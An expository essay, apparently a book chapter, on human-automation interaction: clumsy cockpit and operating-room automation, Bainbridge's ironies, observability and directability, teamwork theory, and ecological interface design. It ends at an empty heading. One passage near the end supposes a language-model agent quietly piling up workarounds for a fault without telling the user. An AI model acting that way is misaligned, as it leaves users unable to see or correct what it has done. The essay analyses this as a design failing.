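Neufeld and colleagues call their tracing tool a cognitive prosthesis, a term they took from the artificial intelligence researchers Kenneth Ford and Patrick Hayes, who used it for machines that amplify human abilities. Woods and Roth's readers, however, would clearly call the tool an instrument.

*Cognitive Orthoses* (Ford, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) uses two medical terms, "orthosis" for something that helps to correct or amplify an ability a person has, and "prosthesis" for something that replaces a missing one. Ford and colleagues approve of both. Their favourite example is a pair of glasses, which extends its wearer's sight but "would never pass a Turing test for being an eye". They oppose the ambition to imitate people, which they associate with Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for human. They write that measuring a machine against human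 performance is like complaining that aircraft do not land in trees.

*What's Wrong With HAL?*, an earlier abstract by Ford and Hayes, discusses chess champion Garry Kasparov's remark that he felt an "alien intelligence" when he played the computer Deep Blue. They think people should welcome this alien quality. Their view fits Woods's interest in diversity, because a machine that thinks differently from its user is less likely to make the same mistakes.

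Other writers use the words differently. Tremblay, Gagnon and colleagues (2022), in *A cognitive prosthesis for complex decision-making*, apply the term to a software toolkit that supports people's own analysis of complex situations. Ford and colleagues call the abacus an arithmetical prosthesis. But the complexity scientist David Krakauer, whose scheme IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies) summarises, sorts aids by what their users can do once the aids are taken away. He counts the abacus as a "complementary" aid because a practised user can calculate on an imagined one. A "competitive" aid, once removed, leaves its user no better than before, and possibly worse. Glasses, the model orthosis, would count as competitive by this test, because they do nothing for their wearer once they come off.

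The disagreement over "prosthesis" is mostly about wording. Ford and Hayes would dislike a program that reduces a physician to typing in data as much as Woods did, and they want machines to be "amplifiers and teammates". A buyer learns very little about an aid from its label. It is more useful to know whether the person using it can follow the work and redirect it before the answer is finished.

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigation on large ships, objects to the word "amplify" in a passage McCarty quotes in *cognitive prosthetics, expert systems*. He argues that tools change which abilities a task requires, and that they seem to amplify people's abilities if one looks only at the product and not at the process. Someone who writes down a shopping list has replaced remembering with writing, reading and not losing the list, without improving her memory. A designer who thinks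 in terms of amplification may check only whether users get more done, and overlook the new skills they need.

Ford and colleagues also want to help people who have lost some of their abilities, for whom the school's presumption that the user is competent may be wrong. Memory and reasoning can decline with age, and the group hopes for devices that restore them as well as enhance them. A man who can no longer remember whether he has taken his pills needs a device that keeps track for him. This device is also a prosthesis in the school's sense, and a good use of one. But Ford and colleagues hold that how well such a device fits its user affects performance more than any other characteristic. An accurate pill reminder doesn't help him if it sounds while he is out of the room.

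## Clumsy automation in cockpits and operating rooms

An autopilot keeps acting until somebody changes its instructions, rather than offering its user an answer to accept or reject. By the early 1990s, Woods and his colleagues at Ohio State University mostly studied machines of this kind. In the overview that opens Sarter and Woods (1993), *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, he treats diagnostic programs, alarms, computer displays and automatic controllers all as machines that take over part of the cognitive work and change the rest. The main worry about expert systems had been whether users could judge an answer before acting on it, but with automation it was whether operators could keep track of what the machine was already doing.

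### Easy in cruise, hard in the descent

Earl Wiener, a psychologist at the University of Miami, used the phrase "clumsy automation" for automation that helps when work is light and adds work when the person is busiest. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports his three-year study of crews at two American airlines who flew the Boeing 757, which had a "glass cockpit" where computer screens replaced many of the dials. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how the automation affected their workload and errors.

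Much of both the benefit and the trouble came from the flight management system, a computer that can fly the aircraft along a planned route. Pilots can enter the whole route, with its altitudes and speeds, page by page on a keyboard with a small screen, or dial in a single heading, speed or altitude on a panel of knobs. Either way, they must also select a mode, the setting that determines which targets the automation follows and how.

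On a hypothetical three-hour flight, the crew type in the route at the gate. During the first hour, the aircraft climbs and levels off while the computer steers and sets the thrust. Very little happens in the second hour, so one pilot has plenty of time to enter the expected runway and the heights for the descent and check them on the map. The automation has made these tasks easier, but they were never the hardest part of the flight.

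Fifteen minutes before landing, the controller assigns a different runway. One pilot has to look down at the keyboard, find the right page, select the new approach, re-enter the height restrictions in a format the computer accepts, check the new path and make sure the right mode is active. Meanwhile the aircraft covers about four nautical miles a minute, the radio is busy, and the other pilot has to keep watch alone.

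The computer may still have saved the crew a good deal of work on average over the three hours. Woods and colleagues argue that designers should look at how a machine affects the busiest periods rather than the average. Nelson, Byers and colleagues, who studied pilot errors for NASA, observed the same pattern in real cockpits. Workload fell mainly during long periods of cruise, when it was already low, and could rise when the landing clearance changed during a descent.

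Pilots can do what they call "escaping" from the computer, which means leaving the keyboard alone and steering with the knobs. This usually works, but they give up the more powerful help just when they are busiest, and they may then lose track of which targets the automation is following.

### What experienced pilots did not know

Nadine Sarter and Woods ran three studies to find out exactly what went wrong when pilots used the flight management system. The studies also appeared as journal articles in 1992 and 1994.

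They began with a questionnaire, mainly to collect pilots' stories about the automation. They sent it to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. Those who replied had flown the type for 944 hours on average. About two-thirds of them agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they didn't understand. With a response rate of 15%, these percentages are a poor guide to pilots in general, since pilots with a story to tell may have been more likely to reply.

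Fifty-four reports described entries that the computer rejected. The airline's aircraft ran three slightly different versions of the software, so a height restriction typed correctly for one could be wrong for another, and the message "Invalid Entry" didn't help pilots find the right format. Another 38 reports concerned how the computer calculated and flew a descent, and 28 concerned mode changes that the pilots had not commanded.

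In one incident, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The crew did so but left the old cruising altitude in the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. After the pilots worked out the problem and started down, the computer flew the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its path, setting off an air traffic control alert and reaching the aircraft's maximum speed. Such events became known as automation surprises, in which the machine does something its operator did not expect or fails to do something the operator did.

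Sarter then observed ten crews in 15 simulator sessions while they trained for the 737-300. The crews soon learned the steps for standard tasks. But even late in training, a pilot who could describe what the automatic throttle does in a normal takeoff might struggle to say what it would do in an aborted one.

The third study was an experiment designed around the problems found in the other two. Twenty airline pilots each flew a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with an instructor acting as both the other pilot and air traffic control. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in service, and six were finishing their training. Fewer than six of the 20 had difficulty with the routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern.

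The pilots did much worse with rarer situations. Just before takeoff, the researchers asked them how they would abort the takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward again after a pilot pulls them back, so the pilot also has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 left out this step. Three of these remembered it when asked directly, and two said they would hold the levers back by hand, "just in case". One of the four who gave the right procedure didn't know the reason for it.

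Seven pilots knew no way to leave the automatic approach mode once it had locked on to the runway's radio beams, and only three knew all three ways. A crew might need to leave the mode within seconds if a controller turned them away from another aircraft. Later the researchers simulated the loss of the beam that guides the descent. The only sign on the main display was that some symbols disappeared, and some pilots looking straight at it took several minutes to notice. One participant said "I never knew that I did not know this" about a gap the experiment had exposed.

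The experiment is good evidence that experienced pilots had such gaps. It doesn't show how often the gaps led to danger, because the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble and often asked pilots what they would do instead of making them do it. They also didn't test pilots of older aircraft, who may have had gaps too. The journalist David Learmount reported that a later review by the American aviation regulator also concluded that pilots "too frequently had limited understanding" of what their automation could do and how it behaved.

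Experience helped pilots avoid the clumsy parts of the automation. For one task at low altitude, 13 of the 14 experienced pilots used the quicker knobs, while five of the six trainees used the keyboard. At 29,000 feet, with time to spare, 11 of the experienced pilots programmed the computer instead. Five of the trainees at some point entered new targets but forgot to engage the mode that would follow them, compared with two of the experienced pilots.

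### Three questions in the cockpit

According to Wiener, pilots in glass cockpits most often asked three questions about the automation: "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" Sarter and Woods used these questions to sort the difficulties they had found.

A pilot needs to know which mode and targets are active to understand what the automation is doing. An altitude set with the knobs can override one in the computer, and the computer's targets may be on a page that nobody has open. In January 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. As Woods and colleagues recount, the crew had apparently entered "33" to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The automation was in a different mode and treated the entry as a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute, which is far steeper. The crew had less than a minute to notice. A British Airways crew had earlier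 confused the same two modes and pulled up after a ground warning, and another airline had two similar incidents on record.

Pilots asked why the automation had changed modes by itself. For example, a pilot might select a rate of climb that the engines can't sustain. As the speed drops, the automation switches to a mode that protects the speed, and the rate of climb changes abruptly. The switch is a sensible safeguard, but the pilot didn't command it and may miss the small label that indicates it.

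The computer's next action is hardest to predict during a descent. Twenty-five pilots reported that they could not picture the path it had calculated, and so could not always anticipate what it would do. Pilots were also often surprised after changing the speed during cruise, because the new speed did not carry over to the descent page. An aircraft they expected to slow down could speed up instead.

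Sarter and Woods traced these difficulties to weak feedback from the displays and to errors in the pilots' mental models of the system. These problems make each other worse, because a pilot who can't see what the automation is doing must work it out from memory and a mental model, and has little chance to discover that the model is wrong.

### A new monitor for heart surgery

Richard Cook, a physician, and Woods also found clumsy automation in the operating room. For *Adapting to new technology in the operating room* (1996), they observed anaesthetists during 22 heart and chest operations after the hospital had introduced a new computer system for monitoring patients. Previously, several devices had each displayed the readings from one sensor system. The new system combined these readings on one screen, with windows that users could arrange and many menu options.

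The screen was too small to show everything at once, so windows covered one another and anaesthetists had to go through menus to find the readings they needed to compare. As a patient got sicker, anaesthetists needed more readings and had less time to spend on the screen.

They coped partly by changing the device, which Cook and Woods call system tailoring. They set up a fixed layout that kept each reading in the same place, much as it had been when the devices were separate. This gave up most of the flexibility that was supposed to be an advantage of the system. During the first three months they used only a small part of its menus. They also changed how they worked, which Cook and Woods call task tailoring. They did their housekeeping on the screen during quiet periods and kept to a few familiar routes through the menus to avoid getting lost.

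Tailoring makes a clumsy device look better than it is. A manager who sees the operations going smoothly may credit the new monitor even though the staff have learned to work around it. But the study didn't test whether patients fared worse than with the old monitors, and some of the trouble may have been the usual difficulty of learning a new system.

An automatic drug pump used in the same kind of surgery posed a more obvious danger. It controlled the flow of drugs for blood pressure and heart rate by counting drops. Woods and colleagues describe several incidents in which the pump delivered a drug when it was supposed to be off, with little or no sign of this. The physicians saw the patient's condition change and did not suspect the pump. In every case they stabilised the patient with other treatment, and nobody was harmed. The pump's alarms were also most frequent while patients were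 coming off the heart-lung machine, one of the busiest times for an anaesthetist.

### Bainbridge's ironies and the substitution myth

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automating more of a job can make the remaining human part harder. Designers often automate because they regard operators as unreliable, but designers make mistakes too, and operators have to deal with the results. Designers also automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people with the rest, however badly those tasks fit together.

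The operator is often left to watch the automation and take over if it fails. People are poor at watching for rare events, and even a motivated person's attention fades within about half an hour. Taking over requires skills that the operator no longer practises and an up-to-date picture of the plant, which takes time to build. An operator who steps in only when something has gone badly wrong therefore needs to be more skilled than one who runs the plant by hand. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they rarely get to practise.

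Bainbridge also argued that if a computer controls a process because it can weigh more factors than an operator can, and faster, the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them. At best, the operator can judge whether the results look acceptable.

Cognitive systems engineers later used the term "substitution myth" for the mistaken belief that a machine can take over one task without changing the rest of the work. The same belief underlies lists that assign each task to a person or a machine, whichever does it better. Woods and colleagues illustrate the point with an alarm clock. Someone setting a clock with hands may be a few minutes off. A digital clock can be set to the exact minute, but someone who confuses morning and evening can set it exactly 12 hours off. Likewise, the flight management system took over much of the steering but gave pilots modes to learn, pages to search and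 targets to track.

The cockpit and hospital studies support this part of the critique well, since in each, new equipment brought new work and new kinds of error. But a machine may still save more work than it adds and prevent more errors than it causes. To decide whether a particular machine is worth having, one has to compare the work and errors it adds with those it removes.

### Safer flying and better feedback

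Defenders of cockpit automation can point out that airlines have far fewer fatal accidents per flight than in the early decades of jet travel, and that automation spread through their fleets over the same period. Orlady (1991), a retired United Airlines captain, argues in *Advanced Cockpit Technology In the Real World* that automation can greatly improve safety if designers integrate it properly with its users. Even Wiener, who warned of new and more serious forms of error, accepted in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit* that the equipment was highly reliable and worked "as advertised".

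We can't tell from the record how much of the improvement came from automation, because engines, ground warning systems, radar and crew training improved too. In a more direct test, airline crews flew the same mission in simulators of the traditional DC-9 and of the MD-88, its glass-cockpit derivative. The differences in performance were small, and all favoured the DC-9, whose crews also rated their workload lower. Errors were about equally severe in both. This test is inconclusive too, because one simulated mission is little guide to rare accidents and the MD-88 was only one design.

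The safety record is a strong argument against removing automation from the cockpit. It also puts an upper bound on the number of airline deaths that clumsy automation could be causing. It is a weaker argument against Sarter and Woods, who agree that automation has made flying more precise and efficient and do not think its problems are inherent in the technology. An accident like Strasbourg may be avoidable even if flying is very safe overall.

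Donald Norman defended automation on different grounds in a 1990 article, attributing its problems to "inappropriate feedback and interaction, not 'over-automation'". One of his cases was a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost power in an outer engine over the Pacific in 1985. The autopilot kept correcting for the uneven thrust, which hid the growing problem from the crew until it could barely correct any further. The aircraft then rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered it. Norman faulted the autopilot for making these corrections without telling the crew. A human copilot, he argued, would probably have remarked that the aircraft kept pulling to one side, and the captain would have started looking for the cause.

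Norman accepts most of what the school says about cockpits, and Sarter and Woods cite him in support of their own argument. However, his remedy is better feedback rather than less automation, an idea the school later developed into the requirement of observability. Better feedback would have helped with the drug pump, the missed mode changes and the descent that failed to start. It would do less for the crew with the late runway change, who know what the computer is doing but have too much to type and need a quicker way to instruct it. It would also do little about Bainbridge's problem of lost skill, because a pilot can watch an autopilot fly perfectly for years without getting any practice at flying.

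## What it takes for a machine to be a team player

The cockpit studies pointed to a need for better feedback from the machine and quicker ways to instruct it. Woods and his colleagues made both into general requirements for a "team player", their term for a machine that people can coordinate with much as they would with a competent colleague.

An early use of the phrase "team player" comes from space flight. *Making intelligent systems team players* (Malin, Schreckenghost and colleagues, 1991), which Woods co-authored, evaluated NASA's intelligent programs for fault management, which help people find and deal with faults in equipment while it is running. Its aim was practical guidance for designers. A year later, *Design for Interaction Between Humans and Intelligent Systems During Real-Time Fault Management* (Malin, Schreckenghost and Thronesbery, 1992) proposed treating the user as one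 of several subsystems, some human and some computer, that share the work. It also distinguished the design of displays and controls from the design of interaction, in which a design team has to work out what information people and programs need from each other to coordinate.

*Field Guide for Designing Human Interaction With Intelligent Systems* (Thronesbery and Malin, 1998) shows what this could involve for Space Shuttle flight controllers. In a hypothetical design meeting, a user objects to a display that gives only the final time a motor took to run. He wants to watch the timer while the motor is running. A specialist in human-computer interaction suggests adding the expected time, and the user asks for two, one for a single motor and one for a pair. With this display, a controller can see that a motor is running slow before it reaches an alarm limit. Nobody had asked for this display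 at the start. Thronesbery and Malin argue that users can't specify innovative software in advance because they have never used anything like it, so they need prototypes to try on realistic problems.

### Observability and directability

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, named two basic characteristics that designers must build in from the beginning. Observability is how well a person can see what the machine is doing, why, and what it will do next. Directability is how easily a person can redirect the machine as conditions and priorities change. Christoffersen and Woods thought that many joint systems perform adequately only because resourceful people make up for machines that show little of what they are doing, as the anaesthetists did with their new monitor.

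Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, show why both are necessary with the example of an aircraft flying on autopilot while ice builds up unevenly on its wings. One wing loses more lift than the other, so the aircraft tends to roll. The autopilot keeps the wings level, which hides the problem from the crew, as on the China Airlines flight over the Pacific. When the autopilot can correct no further, the crew have to take over an aircraft that is already hard to control, without knowing what is wrong.

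Suppose the designers add a gauge that shows the correction growing, but the crew can intervene only by switching the autopilot off. The crew can see the trouble coming, but they must either leave the autopilot alone or fly a difficult aircraft by hand while they deal with the ice. If the designers instead leave out the gauge but let the crew take back control gradually, the crew have no reason to do so, because the wings look level.

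Klein and colleagues describe a flight simulation by Sarter and Woods in which such problems arose. Pilots had programmed an approach with several altitude restrictions when the controller moved them to the parallel runway. The restrictions still applied, and a human colleague would have kept them in mind. The flight computer deleted them when the pilot entered the new runway, and the only sign was that two indications disappeared from the displays. Four of the 18 experienced pilots never noticed or understood what had happened. Of the 14 who noticed at some point, 12 could not recover before the aircraft violated a restriction.

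The first four clearly needed better observability, but it is harder to say what the other 12 needed. Some may have noticed too late for any control to help, while others may have noticed in time but had too much to type. The totals don't separate these cases, and a designer would need to know which was more common before choosing a remedy.

### A theory from conversation

Klein, Woods and their co-authors took their theory of teamwork from the psychologist Herbert Clark, whose 1996 book *Using Language* analyses conversation as a joint activity. Two people talking have to take turns, follow what the other is saying and check that they have understood. Klein and colleagues extended the analysis to relay races, motorway traffic and the coaching of high-school football teams. They knew the analogy had limits, since a conversation has no leader and doesn't follow a plan.

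By their criteria, people are engaged in a joint activity if they intend to work together and what each does depends on what the others do. Two musicians playing the same piece in separate rooms, for example, are not engaged in a joint activity. The partners must be able to predict and redirect one another's actions. They also need common ground, meaning the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share and maintain while working together.

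All of this depends on a Basic Compact, an often tacit agreement between partners to work together, keep coordinating and signal if they drop out. Klein and colleagues illustrate it with two drivers leaving a party. Bob doesn't know the way home, so he follows Alice. If Alice has agreed, she drives more slowly than usual and avoids complicated short cuts, giving up some convenience for the shared purpose. If a friend made the arrangement for them, each may be unsure what the other has agreed to. If Bob then takes a wrong turn, Alice may conclude that he now knows the way and drive off.

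Common ground lets partners say very little and still understand each other. During an operation on a brain aneurysm, a resident anaesthetist treated a sudden drop in the patient's heart rate and paged his senior colleague. The senior looked at the monitors and remarked that the heart was beating fast. The resident replied only that this was better than slow. The senior could tell from this that the fast rate was an overshoot from treating a slow one, and the two could start looking for the original cause. *Grounding explanations in evolving, diagnostic situations*, a report on anaesthetists during neurosurgery, uses their work to examine what an intelligent system would have to do to cooperate.

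Klein and colleagues regard some loss of common ground as inevitable. They repeatedly found a pattern in which one person assumes that another knows something. The second person doesn't know it, and doesn't know that he should, so he doesn't ask. The first person takes the lack of a question as confirmation that he knows.

In one case, researchers simulated a fuel leak in one wing of an aircraft. The crew suspected a faulty gauge. The captain reasoned that a real leak would make that wing lighter and change how the aircraft handled, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having trouble. The first officer said no. It took the crew another ten minutes to establish that the leak was real. Watching the video afterwards, the first officer explained that the aircraft had been handling badly, but he had been able to keep it level. He had assumed that the others already knew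 about the leak.

Norman expected a human copilot to mention such a problem, but this first officer did not, even when asked about trouble. The school holds machines to the standard of a well-coordinated crew, which real crews don't always meet. Still, a better question would have got the answer from the first officer, whereas the crew in the icing example have no way to ask the autopilot.

### Ten challenges for designers

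The researchers turned these ideas into ten challenges for anyone who builds a machine that has to work closely with people.

Predictability, revealing status and intentions, and attention management concern what people can learn about the machine. In the icing example, the crew need to learn, at a useful moment, how much correction the autopilot is applying, how fast this is growing and what will happen at the limit. The usual solution is an alarm that sounds when the correction passes a fixed threshold, but a low threshold sets it off in ordinary turbulence and a high one makes the warning come too late. Some designers have added a sound that plays whenever the automation is active, but users generally remove it as a nuisance. Klein and colleagues report more success with signals that pilots feel on the skin, which let them track the automation without looking away from other work.

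Human partners also judge when to interrupt. At NASA's mission control, a controller who wanted to speak to someone on another subsystem would first listen in on that person's voice channel. If the other controller was dealing with something more urgent, the caller could wait. An autopilot that has no information about what the crew are doing can't time its warnings this way.

Two more challenges therefore concern what the machine can learn about people. It needs adequate models of the other participants, and it has to interpret their signals. For instance, an autopilot might detect that nobody has switched on the de-icing equipment, which would be some evidence that the crew have not noticed the ice and a reason to warn them sooner. Klein and colleagues thought that few programs of the time could interpret their users' signals meaningfully.

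Directability is one of the ten challenges, and goal negotiation and collaborative planning can be grouped with it because all three concern changing what the machine does. One way to make a program directable is through policies, which are limits on its behaviour that people can change without rewriting its code. For example, an airline could require the autopilot to alert the crew when it has used half of its available correction. A separate mechanism enforces the policy, so it still applies if the program is faulty.

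Goal negotiation is more demanding. Ice also reduces total lift and adds drag. An autopilot set to hold altitude will raise the nose to make up for the lost lift, which slows the aircraft. The crew might well prefer to lose some altitude, keep their speed and get out of the cloud. To help them choose, the machine would have to present holding altitude as one of several goals and show the trade-offs of each. Klein and colleagues give the more ordinary example of a route-finding service, which can offer the fastest or the shortest route when a visitor may want the least confusing one. Finding that route requires knowing which streets and landmarks the visitor would recognise.

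Collaborative planning means keeping a plan open to revision while people and machines carry it out. Traditional planning programs were oracle-style aids that took in a set of goals and returned a complete plan as if it would cover every situation. The researchers cite a better model, software by James Allen and George Ferguson for teams of people and robots. The software tracks a plan's progress, evaluates proposed changes and starts replanning when a failure becomes likely.

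The last two challenges are joining the Basic Compact and limiting the time and effort that coordination takes. An autopilot close to its limit is about to disengage, so under the Basic Compact the crew should get notice. But reading and confirming notices takes time. Four runners can usefully share a 400-metre relay, but 24 would lose more time passing the baton than they gained from being less tired. A designer who meets the other challenges by adding messages may therefore fail the last one.

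The theory is a useful source of questions about a design. It rests mainly on observation, incidents and simulations, and Klein and colleagues did not run trials in which crews worked with and without each feature. They also did not weight the challenges by importance, so a designer who can address only three of them has little help in choosing which.

### Adaptive machines and young children

Some of the ten challenges conflict. A machine that models its users can adapt to them, but Klein and colleagues acknowledge that a more adaptable machine is also less predictable. Suppose the autopilot delays minor warnings about ice when the pilots are busy. This may manage their attention well, but silence could then mean either that there is no ice or that the autopilot is delaying a warning. The pilots would have to know its rule for assessing workload to tell which.

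Klein has suggested that operators become reluctant to change how they work if the machine keeps changing to suit them, because they can't tell what effect a new habit will have. Woods and the aviation safety researcher Charles Billings were sceptical of machines that monitor a person's state and adjust to it. They expected difficulties to continue because people and machines differ in their ability to coordinate.

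Klein and colleagues thought that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into a Basic Compact of the kind people make. Some future agents (programs that act with some independence) might join one in a limited form, as a young child can. Such a partner takes words literally, anticipates poorly and misses nuance, so people would have to compensate.

Johnson and Vera (2019) argue in *No AI Is an Island* that a two-year-old child is a remarkably able teammate despite limited knowledge and immature reasoning, and that even dogs make better teammates than the most sophisticated technology then in use. Both comparisons suggest that skill at a task and skill at working with others can develop separately, so a program that beats the world champion at Go may still be hard to work with.

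### Teammate or tool

William Clancey, who had helped build MYCIN's explanations, questioned the vocabulary of teamwork. He thought the goals researchers give software agents are too artificial to support real collaboration, which requires the kind of consciousness that lets someone have a personal project. He preferred to call the machines assistants. Klein and colleagues agreed that people and machines do not work together the way people do with one another, but they kept the words "teamwork" and "collaboration" because these might help designers build machines that surprise their users less often. Like Ford and Hayes, they warned against imitating people where it serves no purpose.

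This defence makes the team a source of design ideas. In a later objection, made in 2007, critics within human–robot interaction research argued that people may distrust robots and reject them as team members because robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self. On this view, calling a robot a teammate could do harm, since people may then expect the loyalty and judgement of a human teammate. The objection is plausible for humanoid robots that talk, but less so for an autopilot with a better gauge, because people are unlikely to think of it as a colleague.

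Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposes powerful tools instead of machine teammates. In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book *Human-Centered AI*, he argues that the urge to make machines humanlike holds back their development. The book contrasts several pairs of design models, and according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review*, he prefers "supertools" to intelligent agents and "tele-bots" to teammates. A supertool is powerful automation that improves its user's performance. A tele-bot is a machine that a person operates, often from a distance. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Shneiderman's laboratory, HCIL, says that a design can have high levels of both automation and human control.

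Johnson and Vera defend the school's position with an argument that depends less on machines resembling people. They base teamwork on interdependence, or how people and machines have to manage their reliance on each other. The same idea underlies coactive design, a method for planning these relationships from the start. Some reliance is unavoidable, as when two parties share a resource, and some is optional, such as relying on a warning or a progress report. Johnson and Vera ask for observability, predictability and directability. The three terms now commonly appear together, and *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), a document on AI-based assistants in aviation, abbreviates them together as "OPD".

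Their example is the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. The original model wandered, changing direction when it bumped into something. A later one, the 980, built a map and planned its route, which made it more efficient. The map and plan also allowed an app to show the owner which areas the robot had cleaned, say how long the job would take and let the owner schedule it. The makers had set out to automate vacuuming completely, but better automation gave the owner more ways to be involved.

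Defenders of tools ask for much the same observability and directability as the school does. A person can want a map of the dirty spots from a vacuum cleaner without thinking of it as a teammate, and the operator of a tele-bot must be able to see what it is doing and redirect it. The two sides differ more over the Basic Compact and goal negotiation, which make sense for a machine that pursues goals over time but hardly for a hammer. The fault-management programs and autopilots that concerned the school fall somewhere in between.

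Bruni and colleagues, who build such systems, found the debate over tools and teammates "quite sterile" and proposed calling the machine a "sidekick". A third metaphor doesn't settle much, because the icing problem is the same whether the machine is called a tool, a teammate or a sidekick. Designers can solve much of that problem by showing the crew how much correction the autopilot has left.

Johnson and Vera also compared self-driving cars, noting that Tesla, which designed for a driver who stays involved, had sold cars for years, whereas Waymo, which aimed to do without one, had no commercial product. Waymo then opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, so designing for no driver did not prevent a commercial product. Its cars can still contact staff for guidance in confusing situations, which fits Johnson and Vera's broader claim that some need for coordination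 remains, although the person coordinating with the car no longer has to be inside it.

### Which challenges language-model agents meet

In 2019, Johnson and Vera fairly complained that voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa avoided real dialogue by giving each request a single response. The language-model agents of 2025 and 2026, by contrast, carry out tasks in many steps, using other software, and can discuss the work along the way. A programmer who asks one to repair a website can usually read its plan before it starts, watch the commands it runs and interrupt with a correction in ordinary language.

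These agents therefore partly meet several of the ten challenges. They are far more directable than a flight computer that rejects an entry in the wrong format. They can keep a plan open to revision, ask what the user meant and explain the trade-off between two goals. They can also interpret many signals that people put into words, but a typed conversation contains little evidence of whether the user is tired or has stopped reading.

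These agents do less well on predictability, because the same request can lead to different actions. The tension between adaptability and predictability has become sharper, since the agents are useful largely because they can try approaches nobody programmed. Long sessions can also reproduce the runway problem. Some agents replace the earlier part of a conversation with a summary to save space, and the summary may omit a restriction the user gave an hour ago. Unless the agent shows what the summary left out, the user will assume that the restriction still applies.

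The icing problem can also arise when an agent meets a failing component and writes code to get around it, then writes more code when the first fix causes trouble. The website keeps working, so the user may learn of the underlying fault only when the agent runs out of workarounds, by which time there is a lot of unfamiliar code to understand. The log may record every step, but a list of several hundred commands does little to direct the user's attention, and reading it adds to the work of coordination. To satisfy the Basic Compact, the agent would have to report early and prominently that it was working around a fault it had not fixed.

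People who run large software services have already been in this position with older kinds of automation. Nash (2024) searched a collection of more than 10,000 software incidents by keyword and analysed 189 that involved automation, such as the programs that spread traffic across servers. People had to intervene to resolve 75% of them. This suggests that when automation is involved in an incident, somebody usually has to step in and will need to find out quickly what the machine has been doing. The figure does not measure how often automation fails, because a fault that a program repairs unaided may never be recorded as an incident.

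## Designs proposed in place of the finished answer

In his 1985 article, Woods offered two alternatives to programs that give answers. One was an adviser that comments on the user's own plan. The other was a display built so closely around the work that the user sees the problem through it, a "conceptual looking glass". Both would be instruments in the school's sense, however much expert knowledge they contained.

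### Displays that show the state of the problem

Woods later developed the looking glass under the name representation design. The designer finds out what users have to judge, then looks for a visual form that makes the judgement easy. At Westinghouse, he and his colleagues studied a safety display for nuclear control rooms that plotted key measurements along the spokes of a wheel and joined the points. The designers scaled the spokes so that a healthy plant produced a regular polygon. A fault distorted the shape, which an operator could notice before reading any number.

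Rasmussen and the engineer Kim Vicente developed a more systematic method called ecological interface design. The word "ecological" comes from the psychologist James Gibson, who held that people perceive directly what their surroundings allow them to do. *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II* starts from the fact that people can't directly observe the properties of a complex plant that matter most for its goals. A driver can see whether a gap is wide enough for the car, but an operator can't see whether a boiler is gaining energy faster than it loses it.

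Ecological interface design builds on Rasmussen's account of how operators control a plant. Much of the time they act from trained skill, almost without thinking, or follow a familiar rule, such as opening a valve when a light comes on. When neither works, they have to reason from their knowledge of the plant, which is slow. In *Ecological interface design* (1992), Vicente and Rasmussen wanted displays that support all three ways of working without forcing anyone to think harder than the task requires. Vicente's *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design* (1991) sets out three design principles. Users should be able to act directly on the display, each constraint on the process should have its own consistent visual cue, and the display should represent the plant at several levels, from pumps and valves up to the purposes they serve.

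Vicente's test case was DURESS, a small simulated plant in which two pumps send water through a network of valves to two heated tanks. The operator has to supply the amount of water demanded from each tank, at the right temperature. A conventional display for such a plant is a piping diagram showing the equipment settings and the state of the tanks.

The ecological display adds a drawing of each tank's water balance. A bar along the top shows the inflow, a bar along the bottom shows the outflow, and a line connects their ends. If the flows are equal, the line is vertical. If more water is entering than leaving, the line leans, and the operator can see that the level should be rising. Suppose eight litres a second are flowing both in and out, but the level is dropping. The vertical line shows that the level should be steady, so either water is escaping somewhere or a sensor is wrong. An operator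 with only the piping diagram could reach the same conclusion, but would have to think of comparing the flows. A similar drawing for energy helps with faults in the heating.

*Ecological interface design and computer network management* reports a comparison in a different field. The researchers built two displays for a simulation of the University of Toronto's campus network, which had 220 nodes. One followed existing practice and showed mainly the physical equipment, while the other, the ecological display, also showed what the equipment was for. Each participant used one display to find and diagnose faults in real time, while the researchers varied the size of the network and the frequency of faults. Participants with the ecological display detected faults faster overall. They also detected more faults and diagnosed them more accurately, but only when faults were frequent. This fits the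 theory reasonably well, since a display that saves mental work should help most when there is a lot of that work to do.

These displays depend heavily on their sensors. A water balance is only as accurate as the flow readings used to calculate it, and real plants don't have a sensor on every pipe. In a simulated process plant, Reising and Sanderson (2004) found that fault diagnosis was best with a fully instrumented ecological display. In related work at the University of Illinois, the designers had to calculate some of the higher-level information from sensors elsewhere in the plant. Operators still detected faults better than with a conventional diagram, but their diagnoses became less accurate. On average, neither display was better for diagnosis and control.

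The method is also easiest to apply where physical laws connect the measurements. Conservation of mass connects a tank's water level to its inflow and outflow, but no comparable law connects a patient's fever to a diagnosis. McIlroy and Stanton (2015) reviewed the applications since 1992 and found differences in how designers had used the framework, so a good result for one "ecological" display may not predict how well another will work.

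### Questions, limits and warnings

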